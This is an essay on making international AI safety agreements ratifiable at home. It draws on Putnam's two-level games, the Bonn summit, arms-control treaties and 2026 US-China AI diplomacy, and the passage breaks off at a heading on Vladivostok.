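# Designing international AI safety agreements that every signatory can present as a win

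## What it means for an agreement to be a win at home

An international AI safety agreement is a commitment between governments to limit, test or report on AI systems that could do serious harm beyond one country's borders. It can include a compute limit, which caps the computing power a party may use to train or run AI models, or the number of AI chips it may hold. It can also set up an evaluation regime, with agreed tests of AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and rules on who runs the tests and who sees the results. Another possible measure is incident reporting, which is a duty to tell others about serious AI failures, misuse or loss of control, or sometimes only a channel for doing so.

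All of these require a government to give up something it values, whether room to build or the option of keeping quiet about a failure. The leader who agrees to this abroad then has to defend it at home to legislators, ministries, companies and voters who took no part in the talks. A deal that satisfies every negotiator can still fail at that stage. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives examples. In the Kennedy Round, the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress would not approve the change. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not keep a promise he made to President Nixon during a dispute over textiles.

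### Two bargains at once

In what Putnam calls a two-level game, a national leader sits at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at one, and party figures, legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the other. A concession that makes sense at the international table may be ruinous at the domestic one, and a leader can tell different stories at the two tables only for so long, because in the end "either energy prices rise or they don't".

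Ratification, in Putnam's broad sense, is any domestic approval that an agreement needs to take effect and last. It can be formal, like the two-thirds vote that the US Senate holds on treaties. Ratification can also fail without a vote, as when a debtor government negotiates an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's labour unions refuse to cooperate. It is not limited to democracies either. The Japanese military, for example, had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Whatever form ratification takes, the domestic choice is close to a yes or no, because both sides must approve the identical text and any domestic amendment reopens the international talks.

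A country's win-set is the set of all possible agreements that it would ratify, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. To illustrate Putnam's diagram with invented numbers, suppose governments A and B are bargaining over a single quantity on a scale from 0 to 100. A wants it low, and its legislature will approve anything up to 60. B wants it high, and its legislature will approve anything from 30 upwards. They can settle anywhere between 30 and 60. If B's legislature becomes stricter and insists on at least 50, the range shrinks to between 50 and 60, and B does better. If it insists on at least 70, there is no deal.

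A tight domestic constraint helps a negotiator bargain until it makes agreement impossible. American negotiators used one in the 1970s, when they repeatedly warned Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept a new canal treaty. But such a constraint also worries the other side, because it raises the chance of involuntary defection, in which a leader who intends to keep a commitment can't because ratification fails at home. Putnam argues that fear of this can be as fatal to cooperation as fear of cheating. In 1985–87, for example, German officials held back from economic coordination partly because they doubted that the Reagan administration could get a promised deficit cut enacted, however sincere the president was.

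Inspections and penalties may deter a government that is tempted to cheat, but they do much less when a leader wants to comply and lacks the votes. In practice the two cases are hard to tell apart, because a government that has decided to cheat has an incentive to blame its parliament.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam built his theory around the economic summit held in Bonn on 16 and 17 July 1978, which he considered the clearest case up to then of a meeting that left all its participants happier than when they arrived. The leaders of Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany attended. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help pull weaker countries out of the slump that followed the first oil shock. The Germans and Japanese answered that countries that managed their economies prudently should not have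 to bail out spendthrifts. They also complained about America's heavy oil imports and its apparent indifference to the falling dollar.

The leaders agreed to address each other's grievances. In the declaration of the G7 (1978), the German delegation promised to propose to its legislature, by the end of August, extra measures worth up to one percent of gross national product. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan said he was determined to reach a growth target about 1.5 percentage points above the previous year's result, and promised to decide by September whether that required more measures. President Jimmy Carter promised to have an energy policy in place by the end of the year that would save about 2.5 million barrels of imported oil a day by 1985. He also said he was determined to raise American oil prices, which federal controls kept low, to the world level by the end of 1980. According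 to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the preparations, Carter had told Fukuda beforehand that his ability to offer an oil pledge depended largely on what other countries would do on growth, trade and aid.

Every one of these pledges already had supporters at home who could not win alone. In Germany, the Social Democrats, the trade unions, and officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry wanted more stimulus. The Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats in the governing coalition, business, the banks and the leadership of the central bank opposed it. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured and might never have got through by himself.

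In Japan, business interests, the trade ministry, the Economic Planning Agency and some ruling-party politicians wanted economic expansion, but the Ministry of Finance resisted. One finance official later attributed the outcome to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics"; a trade official guessed fifty-fifty. In Washington, key economic officials favoured a tougher energy policy, while Carter's closest political aides opposed it, and Congress had blocked attempts to lift oil price controls under three presidents. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder.

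Foreign concessions gave these minorities something new to trade with. An American who opposed dearer oil might accept it in return for jobs in export industries, but those jobs depended on faster growth in Germany and Japan, which an international package could produce and a purely domestic bargain could not. Putnam stresses that nobody's preferences had to change for this to work. The summit made a new option available in domestic politics.

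Putnam concludes that the governments fulfilled virtually every pledge, though some results came late or fell short. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. In April 1979 Carter announced that controls would come off in stages over 28 months from 1 June, which put the last step after the 1980 election and about nine months past the date in the declaration. Fukuda's government produced a stimulus of 2.5 trillion yen. Henry Owen reported in *Memorandum From the Special Representative for Economic Summits (Owen) to President Carter* that American experts thought this a good start but too small. They were right, as growth for the fiscal year came to 5.7 percent against a target of 7, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Japanese economy maintains growth*. Bayne and Putnam note in *The G-7 Summit Comes of Age* that the growth strategy gave way to a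 more austere line after the second oil shock.

### What counts as a win

The leaders spent most of the last session at Bonn arguing about wording. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting*, the French president proposed printing Japan's growth target of 7 percent. Fukuda refused, saying that Japan would be the only country with a published growth target and that he would face criticism at home. He did not mind if the others told people he had used the figure. Carter suggested stating an increase of 1.5 points over the previous year, and Fukuda pointed out that people would add 1.5 to last year's 5.4. A few minutes later he accepted the formula anyway. The target had stayed the same, but the new wording was something he could live with in Tokyo.

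On this view, a win is a claim that a leader can truthfully make to a named domestic audience. The audience must be named because a benefit to the nation as a whole is not enough to get an agreement ratified. Putnam argues that domestic support depends on how gains and losses fall across existing coalitions, and a small concession that wins over an undecided group helps more than a large one that pleases existing supporters.

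A leader's claim of a win has to be true because the other leaders are giving their own accounts at the same time. In his remarks at the close of the summit, archived by the American Presidency Project, Carter listed the German and Japanese growth commitments before the American energy commitment. James Callaghan, the British prime minister, went through the same pledges country by country in a statement to Parliament, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. Opponents in any capital could compare the versions. They would have seen through Schmidt's show of reluctance if his private views had been public. But the claim he needed, that German stimulus had helped secure an American promise on oil, was accurate.

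Some wins are real gains, in which another party does something the audience wanted, such as importing less oil, or the government adopts a policy the audience had previously failed to get. Others, such as Fukuda's formula, are gains in appearance, which change how an outcome looks without changing the obligations. Such gains are not dishonest, and a deal may fail without them, but a deal that offers nothing else gives the audience no real benefit.

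An agreement can also be a win because it avoids a loss. Owen described such a case to Carter in another memorandum in early 1979, when Congress was close to passing trade legislation aimed at Japan. Japanese leaders could justify opening their markets as a way to prevent that legislation. A loss avoided is the hardest win to convince people of, because the loss never happens and opponents can say that it never would have. Perhaps for that reason, Owen also suggested that American commitments to promote exports, raise productivity and burn less oil would let Japanese leaders present their decisions to the public as part of a balanced package. Putnam noticed that negotiators often collude in this way, since each needs the other to get the deal approved.

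Leaders will probably justify AI agreements largely by the losses they avoid, since the main benefit is an accident or attack that does not happen. A leader who can offer only that is in a weak position. A sceptical defence committee can judge more tangible benefits for itself, such as access to a rival's test results or early warning of a failure that could spread.

### The objection that easy agreements are shallow

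If every party can call an agreement a win, the agreement may require nothing of anyone. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make the argument behind this worry in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering scholars who had found that states mostly keep their regulatory treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who cuts rehearsals, finds no increase in mistakes at the next concerts and decides that rehearsals are useless, without checking whether the orchestra switched to easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to write, so they may comply because they chose treaties that require little of them.

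They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a simple model of two countries with high tariffs to show why deep cooperation is rare. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's value, and with the numbers they chose, even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

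Many celebrated agreements look shallow by this measure. SALT II, the US–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues also class the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as shallow, though it is usually cited as a demanding agreement that won wide acceptance. They were studying whether states keep agreements, but their reasoning also applies to whether parliaments approve them, because the easiest way to fit an agreement inside every state's win-set is to ask only for what each state was going to do anyway.

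Putnam argues that the main governments at the Bonn summit adopted policies they very probably would not have pursued on the same scale, or as soon, without it, though he concedes that this is hard to establish. Germany is the best example of the summit changing policy, because opponents of stimulus there were strong and had been winning. The case for Japan is weaker. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Japan to the Department of State*, Fukuda had told American diplomats before the summit that he was already working on measures to reach 7 percent growth, so only the additional stimulus can count as new.

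The American pledge is weaker than Putnam makes it look. Carter said in his April 1979 address that existing law already required oil price controls to end by September 1981, and his 28-month schedule for removing them ended at almost exactly that time. The Bonn summit could have changed only the path, by getting prices to rise gradually from 1979 when a president facing re-election might have preferred to wait. Putnam has evidence for this effect, since supporters and opponents of decontrol agreed that the summit commitment was central to the administration's argument over the winter. Britain's pledge was shallower still, since it promised only to continue its existing policies against inflation.

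The German case still shows that an agreement can be popular with its signatories and change what they do. It also suggests that we can expect this when some group inside the country already wants the change and cannot get it without help from abroad. If nobody at home wants what the agreement requires, yet the leader reports no trouble selling it, Downs and colleagues' suspicion is probably correct.

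An AI safety agreement has to pass a test with two parts. First, each party must be able to defend the deal at home. Checking this means writing down the audience and the sentence the leader would say to it, then comparing that sentence with the text and with what the other leaders will be telling their own people. Second, the agreement must change behaviour. Checking this requires an estimate, preferably made before signing, of what each party would do with no agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation at the time of signature or the trend up to then, and admit that both are crude. The choice of baseline can decide whether the agreement passes. Where computing power is growing fast, a freeze at today's level requires no reduction measured against today but a large one measured against the trend.

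A compute limit higher than anything the parties plan to build would be easy to defend at home but would change nothing. The same is true of an evaluation regime that requires only the tests developers already run and lets them keep the results to themselves. A strict duty to report every serious failure within hours would change a great deal if governments honoured it, but officials who could not justify the disclosure to their own security services would find reasons not to report.

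## Finding out what each government can accept

A drafter can estimate a country's win-set by asking four questions about it:

1. Who can stop the deal, and how?
2. What does each of these blockers fear?
3. What could each of them claim as a gain?
4. What is the least, and the most, that each would accept?

A ministry can block a deal by withholding funding, a security service by refusing access to a site, and a company by declining to hand over a model. People who dislike the agreement but can't stop it don't belong on the list of potential blockers unless someone on that list listens to them.

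The fears need to be specific enough for a drafter to address in a clause. "Inspectors will copy our model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) meets that standard, while "sovereignty" is too vague. The blocker's gain, like a leader's win, has to be real enough for the blocker to claim truthfully.

The range each country can accept can be calculated from the answers to the fourth question. A country's minimum is the highest minimum among its blockers, and its maximum is the lowest maximum among them. A deal is possible only if no blocker's minimum is above any other blocker's maximum, whether they are in the same country or different ones.

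### An invented example

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit each large data centre. The numbers here are invented. A's legislators, who must approve the deal, want at least 8 visits because they expect B to cheat. A's AI companies would accept up to 12. B's foreign ministry wants at least 2, so that B's own inspectors can visit A's sites, but B's security service allows at most 6. No number of visits satisfies both A's legislators and B's security service.

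Only the limits set by A's legislators and B's security service stand in the way of a deal. Persuading A's companies to change their limit would not help, because it was never the obstacle. The legislators want to be confident of learning about a breach, and visits are only one way to learn. They will accept as few as 5 visits if A's government adds money for national monitoring, meaning the satellites and intelligence that A runs itself. B's security service minds the visits less than what the visitors might carry away. It will accept up to 9 if access rules let inspectors count chips without seeing model weights or customer records.

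| What the negotiators add | Least A accepts | Most B accepts | Numbers that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 6 | None |
| Monitoring funds only | 5 | 6 | 5 or 6 |
| Access rules only | 8 | 9 | 8 or 9 |
| Both | 5 | 9 | 5 to 9 |

By these estimates, either change alone would make a deal possible. Making both is still worthwhile because the estimates could be wrong. If the security service's true limit is two visits lower than A's analysts think, monitoring funds alone would not be enough, but both changes together would still allow a deal at 5, 6 or 7 visits.

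Estimates of what a government can accept will often overstate its demands, because a legislator who would settle for less has a bargaining reason to ask for more. Better evidence than official statements comes from past votes, budgets, and how an agency behaved when somebody offered it what it claimed to want.

### Hawks, doves and who is making the offer

What blockers will accept also depends on which leader is asking. The familiar version is that only a hard-line anti-communist like Richard Nixon could have gone to China. Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (*International Security*, 2025) that the pattern holds for democracies and roughly reverses for autocracies.

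Hawks here are leaders who favour confrontation, and doves are leaders who favour compromise. To end a rivalry, a leader must be willing to make peace and able to win support for it at home. Voters know less about the rival than the leader does, so they judge a deal partly by who proposes it. When a dove proposes one, they can't tell whether conditions justify it or the dove simply likes deals. When a hawk proposes one, they infer that it is necessary. A hawk can therefore win support for peace more easily but is less likely to seek it, while a dove is willing but less able to persuade voters.

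Whether credibility or motivation matters more depends on whether a leader faces elections. Leaders who face voters need credibility, which favours hawks, while those who don't can ignore public doubts, so motivation counts for more and doves do better. Goldfien adds that the elites who can constrain an autocrat don't change this, because they are usually experienced in foreign affairs and often supply the leader's information, so they learn nothing new from a leader's hawkish reputation. Foreign counterparts recognise this too, and prefer to deal with democratic hawks and autocratic doves.

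He tests the argument on Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who ended the Cold War rivalry, and on Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat, who made peace between Israel and Egypt. In each pair, an elected hawk dealt with an unelected dove. Approval of Jimmy Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's surged once he began to engage Moscow. Gorbachev replaced old hardliners with officials open to cooperation and showed little worry about public reaction. Sadat carried on when several of his foreign ministers resigned. Gorbachev also needed little persuading when Nixon urged him in 1986 to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer successor.

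The cases differ in many other ways. Egypt and Israel, unlike the superpowers, shared a border and fought over territory. Sadat ruled personally, while party elites constrained Gorbachev. These differences make it less likely that some other shared factor explains both outcomes. But both cases are successes with the same pairing, so they can't show how often an elected dove or an unelected hawk fails. Goldfien partly concedes this and proposes studying the full set of rivalries. The labels are also debatable, since Sadat, the dove, launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973.

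Drafters need to persuade the people who could block an agreement in different ways. American legislators and voters may take a cue from who signed it. Officials in Beijing will look at the clauses, so access rules that protect secrets should matter more to them than any leader's reputation. An American president whom the public sees as soft on China may have to offer extra side payments at home to get the agreement ratified.

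Goldfien suggests that dovish leaders emerging in Moscow or Beijing could matter as much as hawkish ones in the West. He was writing about whole rivalries, but a narrow technical agreement may require less of the leaders on both sides.

### What voters will support

Public opinion rarely blocks an agreement by itself, but elected officials who can block one pay attention to it. Goldfien cites several quantitative studies, including survey experiments by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, which find that people support cooperation with a rival more when a hawk pursues it. Other work he cites finds that voters punish leaders who seem too cooperative with a rival.

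Concessions can still be popular. Just before the Israeli parliament voted on the Camp David accords, 75 percent of Israelis supported the deal and 78 percent supported the concessions to Egypt. Sadat's visit to Jerusalem had helped persuade them that they were getting peace in return. In December 1987, when Gorbachev came to Washington to sign a nuclear arms treaty, 60 percent of Americans agreed that he was different from earlier Soviet leaders.

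Such polls measure support for a finished deal, but survey experiments can help while a deal is still being drafted. In 2013 the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. They randomly varied features including the cost, how countries would share it, how many countries would take part and the penalty for missing a target, so that they could attribute a change in support to a particular feature.

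People preferred agreements that cost less, shared the cost according to familiar ideas of fairness, covered more countries and included a small penalty. Baseline support differed between the four countries, but people in all of them responded to these features in much the same way. This is encouraging for negotiators because a change that wins support in one country need not lose it in another.

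The findings probably transfer only in part to AI. Climate costs reach households through bills, while a compute limit would fall first on a few companies and security agencies. A climate agreement also doesn't require voters to trust one particular rival. And respondents in an experiment hear no hostile campaign, whereas real opponents would have months to attack the weakest clause. The method transfers better than the results. To learn which clauses affect support, a government could ask its own voters, and if possible the other side's, to compare pairs of agreements that differ in the number of inspections, the nationality of the inspectors and the penalty for a breach.

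### What the leaders say about AI

Public positions are the easiest evidence to collect, and in late 2026 there is plenty of it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times during the year:

- **13–15 May, Beijing.** Trump made a state visit, on dates given by Fudan University (2026). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also planned a Board of Trade, which, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, appears to leave out AI and advanced chips.
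- **24 September, Washington.** The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI, which they agreed to call "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents, as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).
- **19 November, Shenzhen.** The leaders talked for an hour beside the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that they expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

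Trump has been consistent in public. On the morning of the September summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At APEC in November, he opposed "any form of robust regulation" (IANS, 2026, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*), though he also said the technology had some bad elements that needed very careful management. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

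Xi, by contrast, said beside Trump in September that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. He repeated the message in Shenzhen, calling for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Gold (2026) saw the contrast with Xi as a sign of how far Trump stood from other leaders, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

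The positions overlap more than that contrast suggests. Trump objects to regulation and to international bodies with power over the United States, but he has not objected to every arrangement with China. Two days before the September summit, he told the United Nations that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That same week, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was proposing that the United States and China notify each other of dangerous incidents. So the American win-set seems to include a bilateral arrangement run by national officials, but to exclude anything American officials would have to call governance.

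Xi's phrase commits China to very little. Roytburg points out that it echoed what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier, and that it lets Beijing look like the responsible party. Neither leader's position includes a number, so a drafter who needs numbers has to look at the blockers.

### Who can block a deal in Washington

The Senate can reject a treaty, and Congress as a whole can withhold money or pass a law that makes compliance impossible. Congress is most likely to act on chips. In September it was considering several bills to limit sales of high-end chips to China and close smuggling loopholes, according to *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026). Harding works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and his brief is a fair guide to what sceptical legislators will hear. He advised the administration to reject any deal that weakens chip controls, and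 to doubt that guardrails nobody can verify or enforce would constrain China.

Legislators who fear cheating and those who fear losing the lead in chips need different answers. The first group could claim inspections in China as a gain. The second could not defend a deal that traded advanced hardware for those inspections, however good the inspections were. Because of the Republican losses in November's midterm elections, new members will also cast some of these votes from January, so an estimate made in the autumn is already out of date.

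Federal agencies can damage a deal without a vote. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several examples from around the May visit. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite imagery, and the Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. In a memo, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI. Federal prosecutors unsealed charges against a California mayor accused of being a Chinese agent 48 hours before Trump landed. There may have been good reasons for each step, and the summit went ahead anyway, but a more fragile negotiation might not have survived them.

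It also matters which agency a foreign negotiator talks to. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order of 2 June that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in the lead, and gives only a consultative role to the standards institute that houses the main AI testing centre. Testing experts could therefore agree an evaluation regime among themselves without the acceptance of the National Security Agency, which probably fears revealing what American models can do.

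The companies can also block an agreement, because that access is voluntary and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. If Washington promised Beijing that every advanced American model would pass an agreed test, one company's refusal could put the United States in breach, an involuntary defection caused by a private firm.

Companies don't all want the same thing. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Amodei wanted governments to start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could meet the proposed rules most easily. Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, told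 the same meeting that he feared concentrated control more than powerful AI. His team had needed an open Chinese model to fight off a hack, because the safeguards on closed American models got in the way. If only the largest laboratories could satisfy an agreement, some companies would support it and others would oppose it.

### Who can block a deal in Beijing

Outsiders know much less about China's blockers, because the leadership debates in private. Analysts most often describe a division between officials who put security first and those who want faster development. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published after the May summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society illustrated this division with the H200, an advanced AI chip made by the American company Nvidia.

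The Trump administration had approved sales of the H200 chip to China, and China's top AI firms wanted it. But Beijing delayed the purchases while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology, and deliveries were still on hold in May. If an American negotiator had offered more H200s in return for a compute limit, the officials worried about dependence would have seen the offer as a drawback.

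By September, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests. Perhaps the balance inside the government had shifted, or China wanted the controls lifted but did not want to rely on the chips. Lee suggests watching shipments, volumes and uses to see which camp is winning.

When Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model with formidable cyber abilities, the official Chinese response was at first that this was hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Lee reports that this gave way to a more practical worry that American firms would build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. She thinks this worry gives Beijing an incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. Chinese leaders also see AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so they are likely to want both guardrails and rapid development.

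China's security services are the most likely to block inspections, which would put foreigners in sensitive buildings. This is an inference from the services' job, not from anything they have published. If Goldfien is right, Xi would have to show such officials that the access rules work. He could also overrule them, which an American president can't do to the Senate. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the forum, doubted that the détente would strengthen unless both presidents restrained their hardliners at home. The Americans did not restrain theirs for long. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

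### The European Union and the middle powers

In the European Union, the Commission normally negotiates international agreements, the member governments conclude them in the Council, and the European Parliament must approve most of the important ones. Member states remain responsible for national security, so an agreement that touches on it may also have to go through national parliaments.

At the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July, the EU called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Shared evaluation standards would let its negotiators claim progress on both. But European lawmakers have just postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note, and a treaty that imposed heavier duties sooner would reopen that compromise. In June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group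 on chip and AI supply chains, so it isn't simply a counterweight to Washington.

Most other governments want access to the technology more than they want limits on it. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Twenty-nine countries have signed up to China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

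These countries have little computing power of their own. The UN's scientific panel put the American and Chinese shares of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 and 15 percent. Countries with little computing power still matter to a compute limit because companies can rent chips abroad, a gap Washington was trying to close in November. A host government that thinks the limit is meant to keep its country poor has little reason to help enforce it. That government might accept the same limit if the agreement also guaranteed its hospitals and universities access to computing power.

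The stated positions leave the most room for governments to exchange information about dangers. American officials can call that dialogue, Xi already asks for communication and coordination, and the leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, discussed incident sharing at their June summit. The stated positions leave almost no room for a global regulator, and nobody has proposed a figure for compute limits. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, it is worth estimating what each blocking government could accept both today and in the week after a serious accident, and having a text ready for each case.

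## Setting limits that each side can call fair

Limits on weapons or computing power are harder to write than the limit on inspection visits in the invented example above, where the same figure applied to both countries. The parties start with different amounts of different things, so a drafter has to choose the form of the limit as well as its level. The form matters at home because most people who judge a deal will see one or two figures and never read the annexes.

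Suppose country A has 1,000 missiles and country B has 600. With these invented numbers, the main forms work out as follows.

| Form of limit | A may keep | B may keep | Who can sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 500 | 500 | 500 | B easily. A's leader must explain a cut five times as large. |
| Equal ceiling of 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | Both, since neither gives up anything it has |
| Equal cut of 50 percent | 500 | 300 | A, which stays ahead. B can say that both sides halved. |
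| Fixed ratio of 5:3 | 500 | 300 | A easily. B's leader must defend a lower rank. |
| Zero for both | 0 | 0 | Both can claim equality, but A destroys 400 more |

The 50 percent cut and the 5:3 ratio leave exactly the same forces, but B's leader would much rather defend the percentage cut. Equal percentages can mislead too, because the result depends on what counts towards the starting total. In 1985 the Soviet Union proposed that each side halve the nuclear delivery systems able to reach the other's territory. That definition included American weapons based in Europe, so the cut would have left the United States with 1,680 systems and the Soviet Union with 1,250, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*.

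A drafter can also set one total and let each side fill it as it likes, which negotiators call freedom to mix. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia each chose its own combination of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) contrasts this with the layers of sublimits in the original START treaty. Freedom to mix suits countries whose forces differ, and armed services find it easier to accept because no clause singles out their weapons. But a rival may fill its total with whatever the other side fears most.

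### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a fixed ratio for capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that governments then treated as the measure of naval power. Article IV (text at ibiblio) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. France had demanded 350,000 tons, and according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, concessions on cruisers and submarines helped persuade it to accept half of that.

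Japan got something in return for accepting a lower number. In Article XIX (contemporary printing, National Library of New Zealand), the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to leave their fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific as they were, so the Americans could not build up Guam or the Philippines into bases for a war near Japan. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet. Isoroku Yamamoto, the naval officer who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought Japan could never win a building race against American industry and called the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties".

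At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan sought 70 percent of American capital ship tonnage but accepted 60 percent. Japanese naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50 percent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be only 43 percent stronger than Japan's under the 70 percent ratio, but 67 percent stronger under the 60 percent ratio. Officers around Katō Kanji, a naval adviser at the conference, never accepted the lower ratio. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 gave Japan almost 70 percent across the smaller classes of warship, but still only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi pushed the treaty through over the naval staff's objections, and a nationalist shot him that November.

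In 1934 Japan sent Yamamoto to London to demand an equal ceiling for all three navies. The Americans and British refused because they had to keep fleets in more than one ocean, so equal totals would have given Japan the stronger force in its own waters. That December Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. The ratio was not the only cause, since Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the military was gaining power over civilian governments. But the ratio gave the military's supporters a complaint that anyone could understand, while answering it required some knowledge of Pacific geography and American shipbuilding.

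### SALT I and the Jackson amendment

In 1972, the United States accepted lower missile limits than the Soviet Union. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May. It froze missile launchers for five years, pending a fuller treaty, at the number each side had or was building. *Vladivostok and Beyond*, a 1975 legal study by Firmage and Henry, gives the land-based figures as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The submarine limits were 710 and 950, but either side could reach its maximum only by retiring older missiles. Gerald Ford's memoir, reproduced by the Ford Library, puts the overall totals at 1,710 and 2,360.

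The Nixon administration could reasonably defend these numbers. The agreement did not count long-range bombers, of which the United States had far more, or limit how many warheads a missile could carry. Ford notes that the Americans had fitted almost half their missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a separate target, while the Soviets had not deployed any. Firmage and Henry write that the United States had twice as many deliverable warheads and much better accuracy. Soviet submarines also had further to travel, so Moscow needed three for every two American ones to keep the same number on station.

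The freeze also stopped Soviet programmes but no American ones, since the United States had no active plans to add launchers. The Soviet Union had been building about 128 submarine launchers a year and had shown that it could build 250 land-based missiles a year. Firmage and Henry calculate that at those rates it would have had 1,200 submarine launchers and nearly 2,800 land-based missiles after five years. Compared with what would have happened without it, the lopsided agreement favoured the Americans.

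Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who specialised in military affairs, objected that "you cannot freeze technology" and insisted that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers", according to a *Baltimore Sun* editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to the roll-call archive Voteview.

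The administration undercut its own case by supporting Jackson after he gave up a harsher proposal. For weeks officials had told congressional committees that American technology made up for having fewer launchers. Then they endorsed numerical equality as the goal. The same week, a Pentagon spokesman said that since the agreements ruled out superiority in numbers, "we are recommending technological superiority". The *Sun* found the combination confusing, "perhaps deliberately so".

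Politics aside, Jackson had a serious point. A lead in warheads or accuracy can vanish within a few years while treaty numbers stay fixed, and the Soviets successfully tested multiple warheads in January 1974. Firmage and Henry disagreed with most of his camp's arguments. They thought the most convincing one was that equal numbers would show a world public unfamiliar with nuclear strategy that the United States was as powerful as anyone. But they warned against adopting parity regardless of the consequences just to ease domestic pressure.

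### Vladivostok

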